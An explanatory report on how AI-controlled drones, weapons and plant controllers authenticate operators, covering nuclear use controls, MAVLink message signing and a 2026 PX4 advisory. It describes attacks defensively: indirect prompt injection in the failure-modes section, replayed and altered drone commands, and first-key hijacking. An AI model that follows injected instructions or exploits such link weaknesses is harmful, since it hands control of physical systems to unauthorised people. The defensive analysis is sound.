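# Securing AI-controlled weapons and critical infrastructure: operator authentication and training

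## What does it mean for an AI system to obey only authorised and reliable operators?

Operator authentication is the part of computer security that deals with how a machine checks who is commanding it. It matters most where a command moves something physical, such as a drone, a gun turret, a pump or a circuit breaker. An operator is a person who commands or supervises such a machine. The company that runs a waterworks or a power grid is its owner, although some laws use "operator" for the company. The computers and networks that control power, water, transport and other physical processes are called operational technology.

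Many of these machines now carry embedded AI, a model that runs on a small computer inside the device. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists fourteen deployed military systems with publicly documented uncrewed or AI functions. One is the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target and reportedly uses AI to find it. In civilian plants, some industrial controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a process in a known safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies. Large language models mostly run in the business network and work on data that the plant exports.

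An authorised operator has the responsible organisation's permission to issue a particular command. A reliable operator is competent, currently fit for duty and trustworthy. A machine can check a command against permissions written down in advance, but it has very little information with which to check whether an operator is reliable at the time.

### One command, from person to motor

A simple order, such as "close the inlet valve" or "fly to the north fence", starts with a person, who may be an impostor, or the right person but exhausted, misinformed or acting under threat. At some plants nobody can tell afterwards who gave the order. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide to running plants on the assumption that an intruder is already inside, notes that operators may share the accounts with the most far-reaching rights.

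The operator then enters the order through a console, which may include a screen, a joystick, buttons or a headset. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it the "physical nexus" between the operator and the weapon, where the operator watches, adjusts and overrides. A distant operator knows what the machine is doing only through the console, so a wrong or outdated display can lead even a reliable operator to give wrong orders. Malicious software on the console is worse, since it can send orders in the operator's name.

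Some consoles will soon contain their own AI. In January 2026, the US military's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into "machine execution" (DIU, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that two companies' bids include OpenAI's technology. Its sources said the technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in targeting. But if the software mistranslates a command before the console signs it, the drones will receive an order that passes authentication even though nobody meant to give it.

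The command link is the radio, cable or network connection that carries commands out and reports back. An outsider may try to block it, listen to it, alter messages or insert new ones. CISA, as quoted by MeriTalk, says attackers "can impersonate a device or modify a message in transit". Reports deserve as much protection as commands, because an operator who sees a false tank level will respond to that level instead of the real one. The link is rarely a single connection. In *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems*, Sheh, Geappen and Harriss trace the connections of a police drone that launches by itself from a rooftop. These run through a control unit, a phone or cellular modem, a public mobile network, one or more dispatch systems and often a vendor's cloud service, and each adds to the number of responsible parties.

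The device that receives an operator's commands contains several computers. According to Sheh and colleagues, a drone has at least a main processor, perhaps a graphics chip for machine vision, and smaller controllers for the motors, battery and radios. A legitimate or malicious update can change the software on any of them, and an organisation's ordinary security tools cannot manage most of them. Checking commands carefully on the main processor is worth much less if another board will accept motor commands from any device connected to it.

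The AI model then fills in what the order left open, such as the route, the object and the speed. Even a faultless order can lead to the wrong outcome at this step. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. They add that operators often cannot see why such a model made a particular decision.

The last link in the chain is the actuator, the motor or valve that responds to whatever electrical signal arrives. It may stick or overshoot, or a faulty sensor may report it closed when it is open. But this end of the chain also offers protection that doesn't depend on who sent the last command. For example, a pressure relief valve opens when the pressure reaches a set level.

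### Genuine, entitled and fit

People often use "secure" to cover three separate questions: whether the sender of a command is who they appear to be, whether they are authorised to give it, and whether they are fit to give it.

Authentication establishes who sent a command, and authorisation then determines whether that sender may give it now. *Authorization*, an explainer from the engineers' association IEEE, notes that a system may still refuse a user who has proved their identity. In one definition collected by NIST, the US standards institute, authorisation has two steps. Someone first grants a person certain privileges, and the system later checks each request against them. When people change jobs and nobody updates their privileges, the system checks their requests against an outdated list.

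*NIST SP 800-63B-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025) sets technical requirements for three levels of authentication assurance. Even the highest level does not establish whether the person has slept.

A port might use a camera drone for night patrols. A guard logs in with her own key card and orders the drone to follow a van through the gate and down a public road. The order is genuine, but the drone should refuse it because the port authorises its guards to fly only inside the fence. The next night, eighteen hours into a double shift, the same guard sends the drone low over the quay to look at a shadow while a crane is swinging there. This order is genuine and authorised, but she is too tired to be giving it, and nothing in the message shows how long she has been working.

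Suppose the whole crew of a pumping station logs in under one account. A technician who left in the spring still remembers the password and starts a pump from home. The company withdrew his authority months ago, but the station cannot enforce that decision because the shared account does not identify who is using it. As the water rises in a storm that autumn, the station makes the opposite error. It rejects a senior engineer who is rested, competent and authorised to open the bypass, because she connects from a borrowed laptop without her key.

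Locking out an authorised engineer is easy to overlook as a failure because it looks like security working. CISA treats it as a serious one. Its zero-trust guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable" and suggests short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts. Each account also gives an unauthorised person another possible way in, and no setting seems to remove both risks.

### Signing and encryption

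Message signing is the main technical means of telling a genuine command from a forged one. In the simplest version, the console and the device share a secret key, which is a long random number. Before sending a message *m*, the console feeds it and the key *k* into a fixed mathematical function *F*, which returns a short code, *t* = *F*(*k*, *m*), and attaches the code to the message. The device computes *F*(*k*, *m*) from the message it received and acts only if the two codes match. If someone changes "close" to "open" in transit, the codes no longer match. A forger without the key can only guess the code, and a guess at a 64-bit code has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of being right. The message also needs to include a counter or timestamp, because otherwise an eavesdropper could record a genuine order and resend it later.

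A signing code leaves the message readable to anyone who intercepts it. Encryption makes the message unreadable without a key, but it does not always show that the message is genuine. With some methods, an attacker can alter the encrypted text without being able to read it, and the receiver cannot detect the change. Many encryption products add a signing code by default, but Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, a report on interviews that CISA held at infrastructure companies, says that users still need to verify that theirs does. It also reports that many of the people interviewed took secure communication to mean encrypting everything, and worried that they could then no longer monitor their own networks.

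CISA ranks integrity and authentication above secrecy for most industrial plants, partly because encryption can add delay where timing affects safety. It also reports that most operational technology networks have neither authentication nor encryption. Secrecy matters more for a military drone, because an enemy who can read its orders learns where it is going.

One of the two key arrangements is a shared key, as in the example above. It is fast and suits small processors, but everyone who can check a code can also produce one. If ten operators and a drone hold the same key, a valid code doesn't identify which of them made it, and anyone who extracts the key from a crashed drone can make valid codes too. MAVLink, a message protocol that many small drones use, offers shared-key signing as an option.

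Public-key methods use a pair of numbers instead. The private key makes the signature and stays with the operator, on a card or in the console. The public key can only check signatures, so every drone in the fleet can carry it, and a thief who opens one can't use it to forge a signature. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) lists signatures among the mechanisms behind everyday email and online banking. Public-key methods require more computation and a good deal of administration. Somebody has to vouch for which public key belongs to whom, normally with a certificate that expires on a set date, and the certificates have to be renewed.

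With either arrangement, a valid signature proves that some holder of the key produced the message. Linking the key to a particular person depends on cards, passwords, locked rooms and staff habits.

### Four kinds of failure

These systems fail in four ways, and a remedy for one often does nothing for another. The examples in the table all concern the same imagined pumping station.

| Kind of failure | Example | Does message signing stop it? |
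|---|---|---|
| An outsider forges a command | A stranger on the network sends "stop pump" | Yes, if the keys stay secret and the device checks every command |
| An insider misuses access | An employee with a grudge stops the pump | No, though it can help to show whose key sent the order |
| An entitled operator errs | A tired operator stops the wrong pump | No |
| An input that is no command steers the AI | A false sensor reading leads the model to stop the pump | Only in part: it can protect a reading on its way from the sensor, but not what the sensor picks up |

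Outsiders are the best-documented danger. In December 2025 an attacker compromised control systems at Polish renewable energy plants, a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturer, according to a CISA alert republished by Florida International University. An outsider who steals a working key or password belongs one row down in the table, because the machine can't distinguish that intruder from the employee.

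Narrow authorisation limits the damage an insider can do. A resentful employee who is authorised to command the whole station at any hour could do far more harm than one who is authorised to run only one pump during one shift. CISA recommends granting the most powerful access only when someone needs it and for a limited time, where that does not endanger safety. Narrow authorisation cannot stop an insider from giving a harmful order that falls within their job.

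Error by an authorised operator is harder to picture as a security problem, but Sheh and colleagues give an example that involves no attacker. A pilot tells a drone to fly slowly forward into a strong headwind. The drone compensates for the wind automatically, so it appears on screen to move slowly while it is flying fast through the air, close to its mechanical limits. The pilot, seeing a slow drone, orders a complicated manoeuvre and may lose the aircraft. The automation that made the drone easier to fly also hid how close it was to its limits. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, is another source of operator error. CISA and its partner agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information whenever the AI misses it, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

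AI widens the fourth kind. A false satellite-navigation signal can mislead a drone about its position whether or not the drone uses AI, but a model that interprets camera images or text has many more inputs that can change what it does. In indirect prompt injection, somebody places text or images where an AI system will process them, and the system follows them as instructions. An input can also cause harmful behaviour when nobody intends to manipulate the model. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical border-patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and starts or recommends return fire. Checking whether the sender was genuine, entitled and fit would not prevent this, because nobody sent a command.

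### What AI does to the stakes

With a conventional remote control, each hand movement produces one machine movement, so a mistaken or forged command does little harm before somebody notices. With AI, one operator's command can direct many actions by many machines, so anyone who can impersonate that operator can control them all. Aviation Week's *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations* reports that the Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated one operator controlling several aircraft. According to NextGen Defense, a military news site, the Pentagon is starting to move from training troops to fly individual drones towards preparing them to command whole swarms by voice.

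There are also fewer people between an order and its effect. A dispatcher who read a drone's data before passing it on might have noticed that it made no sense, but Sheh and colleagues observe that connected systems now directly take in mission data that humans would once have handled. CISA cautions that when a model directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises building in points where a human must step in.

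It also becomes less obvious which act counts as the command. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports on a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target but relied on a map that a human had drawn. If the map limits where the drone may strike, it is part of the order to strike, and a person who can secretly edit it has some of the power of a person who can fire. Puscas describes three recognised ways of controlling an autonomous weapon: limits on the weapon itself, such as its target types; limits on where it may operate; and human supervision during use. An organisation can set both kinds of limits hours or weeks before launch, so a system that authenticates only live commands lets anyone with access to the file change them.

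## How do nuclear weapons prevent unauthorised use?

Nuclear weapons offer the oldest worked answer to the problem of unauthorised use, and the US arsenal is the best-documented case. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never at any other time or for any other reason. Insiders call this the always/never rule.

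The two halves of the rule conflict, because any lock that stops a thief can also block a valid launch if it jams or the code is unavailable. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, that civilians keep control. They report that between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations, up to seven senior commanders had advance authority to launch, in case an attack killed the president or cut him off. Such a commander must hold everything a launch requires, so a lock whose code stays in Washington would defeat the arrangement. He must also be able to issue an order that looks valid to everyone below him, so they could not tell from the order whether he was following his instructions.

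### Coded locks

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until somebody enters the right code. PALs were originally meant to keep allies from taking control of US weapons stationed with their forces. In late 1960, members of a congressional committee visited NATO countries where allied forces held such weapons, and came back worried about who had custody. Their scientific adviser, Harold Agnew, had recently attended a briefing at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US weapons. According to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), the PAL originated when Agnew realised that a safety switch presented at that briefing could also solve the custody problem. The switch sat inside the weapon's case and closed only when it received a particular series of electrical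 pulses from outside. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons deployed to support NATO, and the laboratories received an extra $23 million.

Much of the military disliked the locks. The armed services insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action link, and Stevens met officers who still resented the device many years later. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a set of lecture slides drawn from unclassified sources, writes that officers resented the suggestion that nobody could trust them and feared the locks would fail in war. He says the generals accepted the locks because they could then place weapons nearer the front without giving the Soviet army a usable bomb if it overran them.

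The earliest locks were mechanical combination locks, and the first permissive action links (PALs) were electromechanical switches with four-digit codes. Bellovin reports that by 2004 the newest model contained a microprocessor, and recent codes had six or twelve digits. Different codes could arm particular groups of weapons, disarm them, test the lock or change its key. Entering too many wrong codes would permanently disable the weapon. Replacing the mechanical locks took decades, and half of all locks were still mechanical in 1981.

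Much of a code lock's security comes from limiting wrong tries. If a lock has *d* digits and allows *k* different guesses, a guesser's chance of success is *k*/10^*d*. With ten guesses, that chance is one in 100,000 for a six-digit code and one in 100 billion for a twelve-digit code. Without a limit, a machine trying a thousand codes a second would run through every six-digit code in about 17 minutes. Because guesses are limited, the lock's code can be far shorter than the keys used for message signing and still be good enough.

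Sandia also had people try to defeat the locks, a practice it called blackhatting. The National Security Agency spent about two weeks trying to pick the code of a prototype and failed. John Kane, an engineer in the same Sandia division as the inventor, didn't accept that as proof and found a way after some imaginative experiments. Stevens suggests that a tester's deep knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence from the designer, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on outside audits.

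Some weapons have further defences. A crew can trigger a command disablement system to wreck essential parts without an explosion, and an active protection system does similar damage automatically when it senses tampering. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) credits the permissive action link (PAL) only with delaying a deliberate unauthorised detonation, though a delay is enough if armed guards are on their way.

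### Strong links and weak links

A permissive action link (PAL) guards against unauthorised people, while strong links and weak links guard against accidents such as a plane crash, a fire or a lightning strike. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts needed for detonation. Energy can pass through it only by way of strong links, which are rugged switches that respond only to one pattern of long and short pulses. A modern weapon has two strong links, each with its own pattern, so that a flaw in one leaves the other working. A person has to enter one of the patterns to signal human intent, and the weapon must not store it. The other pattern usually comes from sensors that recognise the weapon's proper flight path.

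A weak link is a part that the weapon cannot detonate without and that engineers design to fail early. In a fire that could damage the strong links, the weak link should already have failed, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. The Department of Defense requires the chance of premature detonation to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident.

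Strong links do not authenticate the person arming the weapon, though they are easy to confuse with controls that do. A strong link's intent pattern shows that somebody meant to arm the weapon, but not who. Bellovin notes that this 24-bit pattern is not even classified, although a single wrong bit makes the switch lock up.

Sandia insisted on keeping safety devices separate from use-control devices, partly because their switches need to close at different times. Safety switches should close as late as possible, after the weapon is irrevocably committed to its target, while use-control switches should close soon after authorisation arrives, so that the crew is ready. Stevens describes a conflict between these requirements in the B61-5 bomb, which ageing F-4 aircraft carried for NATO. The F-4 could not send the intent signal in flight, so Stevens wanted the loading crew to enter it on the ground,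 at the same moment as the PAL code. The Air Force instead put reliability ahead of safety by switching the strong link out of the circuit at loading, and the bombs stood on alert in peacetime with one of their two safety features bypassed.

### Two people, and a row of zeros

Under the two-person rule, at least two screened people who know the task must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. War on the Rocks, an online journal of defence analysis, explains that people far below those with the authority to use the weapons have the ability to use them, and that the rule divides this ability among several people. A Department of Defense directive also separates knowledge from access by barring people cleared for "Sigma 14" information, which concerns how someone might defeat a weapon's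 controls, from any two-person team that could reach a weapon.

The Minuteman III, a land-based missile, requires an enabling code before its crew can launch it. Air Force Global Strike Command compares entering the code to cocking a pistol. The two-person crew must then cast what the command calls a launch vote.

Accounts differ on how much the code contributed in earlier decades. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that before 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military answered that a "code consisting of eight zeros has never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

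Blair (2015) replied by citing a 1973 technical manual, in which the code wheels are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist, which contains no step for entering anything else. The normal setting doesn't quite prove what the setting was at launch, so Blair also relies on that missing step and on what he and other crew members remember. His better evidence is a declassified history by Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles. According to the passage he quotes, the 1977 modification removed the enabling code from the launch centre, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order. If the quotation is accurate, crews before the modification already had the code and needed nothing from outside to enable the missiles, so it hardly matters what the digits were.

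The change came about because the command wanted fewer crews. This meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one crew member nap on duty. According to Blair, crews were already doing this, in breach of the two-person rule. Once napping was officially allowed, a code from outside had to provide some of the protection that a second alert crew member was meant to provide.

### Checking the people

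The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers people with nuclear weapons duties and is responsible for keeping drunk or suicidal people away from the weapons. Before assigning anyone, the military runs a security investigation and a medical screening, reviews the person's file, verifies professional qualifications and holds an interview. The qualifying criteria quoted in The President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* include being dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient, with a new investigation every five years. Evaluation is supposed to be continuous after that. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), certified military members also take a drug test every calendar year.

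A certifying official decides who may perform nuclear duties. Unfavourable information can lead to suspension from those duties, and a person who no longer meets the standard loses certification. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) lists the grounds for mandatory removal, which include drug trafficking, severe substance use disorder, failed treatment for alcohol use disorder, loss of a security clearance, and the official's loss of confidence in the person. A Department of Defense instruction from 2012 specifies that removal is not a punishment. This matters because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide their own troubles and their friends'.

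*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) reports that the programme covered 119,625 people in 1975 and removed 5,128 of them (4.3%). In 1990 it covered 66,510 and removed 1,900 (2.9%). Over the whole period it removed about 66,000 people, 30% of them for drug abuse. Abrams credits most of the fall in the rate to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced from 1981. He also infers that at least 1,900 unstable people are in the nuclear forces at any one time, but the data don't support this. The 1,900 are people removed over one year, some of them for poor attitude or after a court martial, and the figure doesn't include troubled people nobody noticed.

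Personnel screening can fail when people do not report warning signs. Abrams describes a run of cases connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself in a guard tower after talking of suicide for weeks. A year later a missile technician killed two crewmates, a pawnshop clerk and himself. The Navy then learned that people had known the technician drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. Both men were certified, even though the screening rules already covered such behaviour.

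Fatigue and boredom are more ordinary problems. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that three officers at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota lost their certification after falling asleep while holding classified launch code devices. Chatham House, a London policy institute, links such lapses to repetitive work, and mentions an officer caught sleeping with a door open in 2013. Abrams quotes a description of the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) as "a peacetime program" whose procedures may be impractical in wartime, when reliability would matter most.

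Even so, *A Perfect Record* (Rowan, 2015) finds no case of an accidental nuclear detonation or an unauthorised launch, despite several close calls. This is good evidence that the layers of protection work in combination, but weak evidence for any single layer. If Blair is right, the Minuteman force had no unauthorised launch in its first fifteen years even though no launch code was withheld from its crews.

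### What carries over to drones and plant controllers

The most obvious difference is scale. Bangor had 1,024 certified people for 1,700 weapons, or about 0.6 per weapon. At that ratio, a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 small drones would need about 60,000 certified people, nearly as many as the entire PRP had in 1990. The comparison is rough, since many of Bangor's people were guards or technicians and one operator may command many drones. Even so, nobody is going to screen every drone pilot or pump operator like a missile crew, and licensing for civilian operators is much less demanding.

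Cost supports the same conclusion. A nuclear weapon is so expensive and dangerous that a costly lock is easy to justify. If each of those imagined drones sells for $500, a $50 security part adds 10% to its price and $5 million to the cost of the whole fleet. A more expensive part is easier to justify for a plant controller, but replacing a controller may mean stopping the process it runs.

Custody may be the most fundamental difference. A permissive action link (PAL) only has to delay a thief until guards retake the weapon. An enemy who picks up a crashed drone can work on it for months, and tamper protection on small devices is limited. Infrastructure controllers stay on the owner's property, but often in unstaffed buildings, and an intruder may reach them over a network. Network access also makes it risky to limit wrong tries. The limit stops a thief from guessing a bomb's code, but a stranger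 could deliberately send wrong codes to a networked pump until it locked out its own operators.

Operators of nuclear weapons also receive orders to use them far less often than other operators give commands. A missile crew may wait a whole career for an order that never comes, while drone pilots and plant operators give commands all day, sometimes with seconds to decide. Feaver and Geers point out a similar difference within the US military, which has always prepared for nuclear war without fighting one but has its computer networks attacked in some form almost constantly. Requiring a second person to approve each command would be slow, and people would find ways round it, as the missile crews did in order to sleep.

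A nuclear bomb is safe when disabled, so its designers can have it disable itself whenever there is doubt. Shutting off a drone over a crowd or a drainage pump during a flood is dangerous. Weak links, which are parts designed to fail early and disable the weapon, therefore suit a drone's warhead much better than its motors.

Some of the design transfers to AI-controlled systems. Bellovin's advice for ordinary computer security is to find the one path that every use must take and block it there. On a drone, that path is the circuit that arms the warhead or drives the motors, and a block there works whichever board sent the command. The rule that a weapon may not store its own intent signal looks even more useful with AI, because a model can't supply a code that isn't stored in the machine. Two-person approval is practical for rare decisions made in advance, such as changing the map of where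 a drone may strike or the pressure limit in a controller. Only a few people can make those changes or have the signing keys, so they can be screened properly.

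## How does a drone check that a command is genuine?

A drone may receive several messages a second from its ground station, too many for a person to approve by hand, so the check must be automatic. It must also fit into the few bytes that a cheap radio can spare. The best-documented public example is MAVLink, an open protocol that Lorenz Meier released in 2009 to carry commands to a drone and reports from it. *Micro Air Vehicle Link (MAVLink) in a Nutshell* (Koubâa, Allouch and colleagues, 2019) describes how it is used by ArduPilot and PX4, the two leading open-source autopilots (the software that flies the drone). The first version of MAVLink gave a drone no way to authenticate a sender. Version 2, released in early 2017, added optional message signing.

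### Thirteen extra bytes

A MAVLink message travels as a packet, a short string of bytes. *MAVSec* (Allouch, Cheikhrouhou and colleagues, 2019) describes the packet as a 10-byte header with the sender's number and the message type, then up to 255 bytes of content, then a 2-byte checksum. The checksum catches accidental errors but does not stop forgery, because anyone who changes the content can compute a matching checksum.

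Signing appends 13 more bytes, which MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* divides as follows:

- 1 byte for the link number, which distinguishes, for example, a Wi-Fi connection from a telemetry radio
- 6 bytes (48 bits) for a timestamp, which counts units of 10 microseconds since the start of 2015
- 6 bytes (48 bits) for the signature

The drone and the ground station both hold the same 32-byte secret key. The sender computes

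signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + content + checksum + link number + timestamp)

where "+" means joining the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a public function that turns any string of bytes into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from the number to the string. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results.

*Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) calls MAVLink's signature an HMAC, but it is a single hash of a key followed by the message. Someone who sees all 256 bits of such a hash can add to the end of the message and compute the new hash without knowing the key. An HMAC prevents this by applying the hash function twice. MAVLink sends only 48 of the 256 bits, so an attacker doesn't see most of the hash needed for this attack.

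### When the drone discards a packet

A receiver should discard a signed packet in any of these cases:

- The signature does not match the receiver's own calculation.
- The timestamp is older than that of the previous packet in the same stream, meaning from the same part of the same system over the same link.
- The timestamp is more than one minute behind the receiver's own.

The two timestamp rules are meant to stop replayed commands. Suppose an operator orders a drone to land at 14:00 and a nearby eavesdropper records the packet. The recording carries a valid signature, so the eavesdropper doesn't need the key. At 14:10, when the drone is flying again, the eavesdropper transmits the recording. Its timestamp is now 60 million units old, ten times the limit, so the drone discards it. Transmitting it after five seconds would normally fail too, because the console will have sent newer packets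 by then. The eavesdropper can't replace the timestamp with a fresh one either, because the signature covers it.

All this depends on clocks. The counter will not run out until about 2104, but many drones have no clock that keeps running when the power is off. The MAVLink project advises saving the timestamp at least once a minute and correcting it when the drone gets a satellite fix. PX4 saves it when somebody installs a key and again when the drone is shut down properly. But PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* acknowledges that most people turn a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved value usually dates from when the key was installed. Protection against replay therefore seems weakest just after power-up, and waiting for a satellite fix before take-off should help.

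A wrong clock can also shut out the rightful operator. In *When Connectivity Is Not Enough*, Sonaglio, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) set a console's clock back to 1 January 2020, and the drone rejected the console's genuine commands. MAVLink has a partial remedy: a device should adopt any later timestamp it receives in a correctly signed message. The experiment suggests that this is not enough on its own.

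Even with signing on, PX4 accepts unsigned heartbeats, which show that a system is present, and unsigned reports on radio quality. Earlier in 2026 it also accepted unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft on any link, because the receivers that produce them generally can't sign. These warnings aren't commands, but they can make the drone move to avoid an aircraft, so anyone on a link could move it by reporting an aircraft that didn't exist. PX4 now accepts unsigned ones only on a link that the owner has set aside for a traffic receiver.

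### How hard is a forgery?

A command with 33 bytes of content takes up 45 bytes with its header and checksum. Signing adds another 13 bytes, an increase of 29%. Common telemetry radios for small drones send between 19.2 and 250 kilobits a second, according to *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT*. At the slowest speed, the extra 13 bytes take about 5 milliseconds to send.

A forger without the key has to guess the signature at random from 2^48 (about 281 trillion) possibilities. At 1,000 guesses a second, a correct guess would take about 8,900 years on average. The forger has an even chance of succeeding within about 6,200 years.

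The link's limited speed is part of this protection. Sending a thousand 58-byte packets a second takes 464 kilobits per second, more than the fastest of those radios can carry. An attacker making a million guesses a second over a fast network connection would still need about nine years on average, and the owner would almost certainly notice some 464 megabits reaching the drone every second, so 48 bits looks adequate for a small drone.

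Guessing the key itself is hopeless if the key is random, since 32 bytes allow 2^256 possibilities. But MAVLink lets owners make the key from a typed passphrase. *Add MAVLink 2 message signing support* (DonLakeFlyer, 2026) describes how QGroundControl, a popular console program, does this. An eavesdropper could test likely passphrases against a recorded packet without contacting the drone, so the figure of 8,900 years holds only if the key can't be guessed.

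Sonaglio and colleagues tested whether an attacker could alter genuine commands as they crossed a 5G phone network, which is a more realistic threat than guessing. The network's radio encryption ends at the base station, where messages are briefly readable before they travel on. The researchers took control of a simulated base station and rewrote the navigation commands that passed through it. The drone flew where they chose, while everything at the ground station looked normal. Encrypting the next stretch of the network didn't stop the attack, because the commands were changed before that encryption began. MAVLink signing blocked every altered command, and commands took around 20 milliseconds to arrive with or without it. The experiment is good evidence that signing works end to end, but it ran entirely in software on a single host computer, so it is weak evidence that a small flight computer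 would handle signing as quickly.

### The 2026 advisory on PX4

Signing protects a drone only if someone has turned it on, and MAVLink does not require authentication by default. Without signing, anyone who can reach the drone's MAVLink connection can send it any message, including one that opens a command line on the flight computer. CISA's advisory *ICSA-26-090-02* (31 March 2026) describes this weakness in PX4, catalogued as CVE-2026-1579. Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation reported the problem. CISA listed transport, emergency services and the defence industry as the sectors concerned, and knew of no public exploitation at the time.

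The advisory rates the severity 9.8 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, and NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) shows 9.3 under version 4.0. Both scores count as critical, and both are based on a connection that an attacker can reach without a password or anyone's help. A PX4 drone on a well-protected radio link is in much less danger.

CISA recommends, following PX4, turning on message signing for every link except USB. It also advises owners to keep control systems off the internet and behind firewalls. A software update alone does not remove the weakness, because a drone running PX4's current version, 1.18, still accepts every message if it has no key.

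PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* describes the open default as intentional, for development and testing. It makes securing the link "the responsibility of the system integrator", the firm that builds the autopilot into a finished drone. The integrator can turn on signing or secure the link underneath MAVLink with an encrypted radio or a virtual private network. PX4 considers an encrypted link sufficient by itself if the encryption also authenticates, and notes that this method uses standard, reviewed cryptography. By contrast, nobody has audited PX4's own signing implementation.

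PX4's developers have good reason not to supply a key. They can't know which radio a manufacturer will fit, and a key that came with free software would be public and identical on every drone, so someone has to install a secret one later. But the software also lets a drone fly without a key, when it could keep the motors off until someone either installed one or declared that the link had other protection. That would annoy developers, but leaving protection optional has not worked well. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) finds that uptake of MAVLink signing remains limited, and attributes this to hardware and performance constraints. Compatibility is probably another reason, since a device whose software doesn't support signing must discard signed packets, and an old camera or antenna tracker may stop working when the owner turns signing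 on.

Signing also came late to PX4. In *Message Signing In PX4*, a thread on the project's forum, John pointed to a proposal that had been open since 2021. Someone replied that there were probably better ways to secure the link than adding more to MAVLink messages. QGroundControl's developers merged support for signing only on 20 March 2026, eleven days before the advisory.

The older text of PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that in version 1.17 a separate setting controlled signing and was off by default, so an owner could install a key and still have no protection. Version 1.18 removes the setting, and signing now starts as soon as the drone has a valid key. It covers every link, including USB. Owners who used signing in 1.17 have to install their keys again, according to PX4's release notes.

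PX4 version 1.17 accepted keys only over USB, but version 1.18 accepts them over any link as long as the motors are disarmed. Replacing a key requires a message signed with the old one, but installing the first key does not, so whoever reaches a new drone first can install their own key and lock out the owner. PX4 therefore tells integrators to install the key over a trusted connection before connecting the drone to an untrusted one.

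### The signature identifies a console

Under PX4's scheme, the ground station and the autopilot share one key with any onboard computer, camera or camera mount that communicates with them. Each packet's header contains a number identifying its sender, but any holder of the key can enter any number. Malicious software on the camera could therefore sign an order in the ground station's name, and the drone could not distinguish it from a genuine one. An investigator might not be able to distinguish them afterwards either. The MAVLink project advises developers to strip signatures from log files so that attackers can't collect them, which also removes potential evidence.

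Signing does not verify who is at the console. DonLakeFlyer explains that when QGroundControl receives signed packets from a drone, it tries each key it has stored and sets up the link with the one that fits, without any action by the user. This is convenient, and people might well leave signing off otherwise. But because the drone authenticates only the laptop, the port's night guard, her supervisor and a thief with her unlocked laptop all produce the same signature.

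The shared key also doesn't limit which commands its holder can sign, so anyone who can sign a command to tilt the camera can also sign one to end the flight. Signing doesn't ensure that a command arrives, either. In another of their experiments, Sonaglio and colleagues used a commercial 5G core and had one subscriber's device flood the drone's connection with traffic. Of 210 commands, 12 never reached the drone, although it stayed connected throughout.

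### Individual keys and certificates

The table compares several design options for letting drones tell consoles apart in an imagined fleet of 10 consoles and 50 drones.

| Arrangement | Secret keys in the fleet | What an accepted command shows | Work after a thief takes one console |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | 1 | Some device in the fleet sent it | Install a new key on the other 59 devices |
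| A separate key for each pair of console and drone | 500 | Which console sent it | Delete one key from each of the 50 drones |
| Certificates | 60, plus the issuer's own | Which console sent it | Send every device a notice that cancels the certificate |
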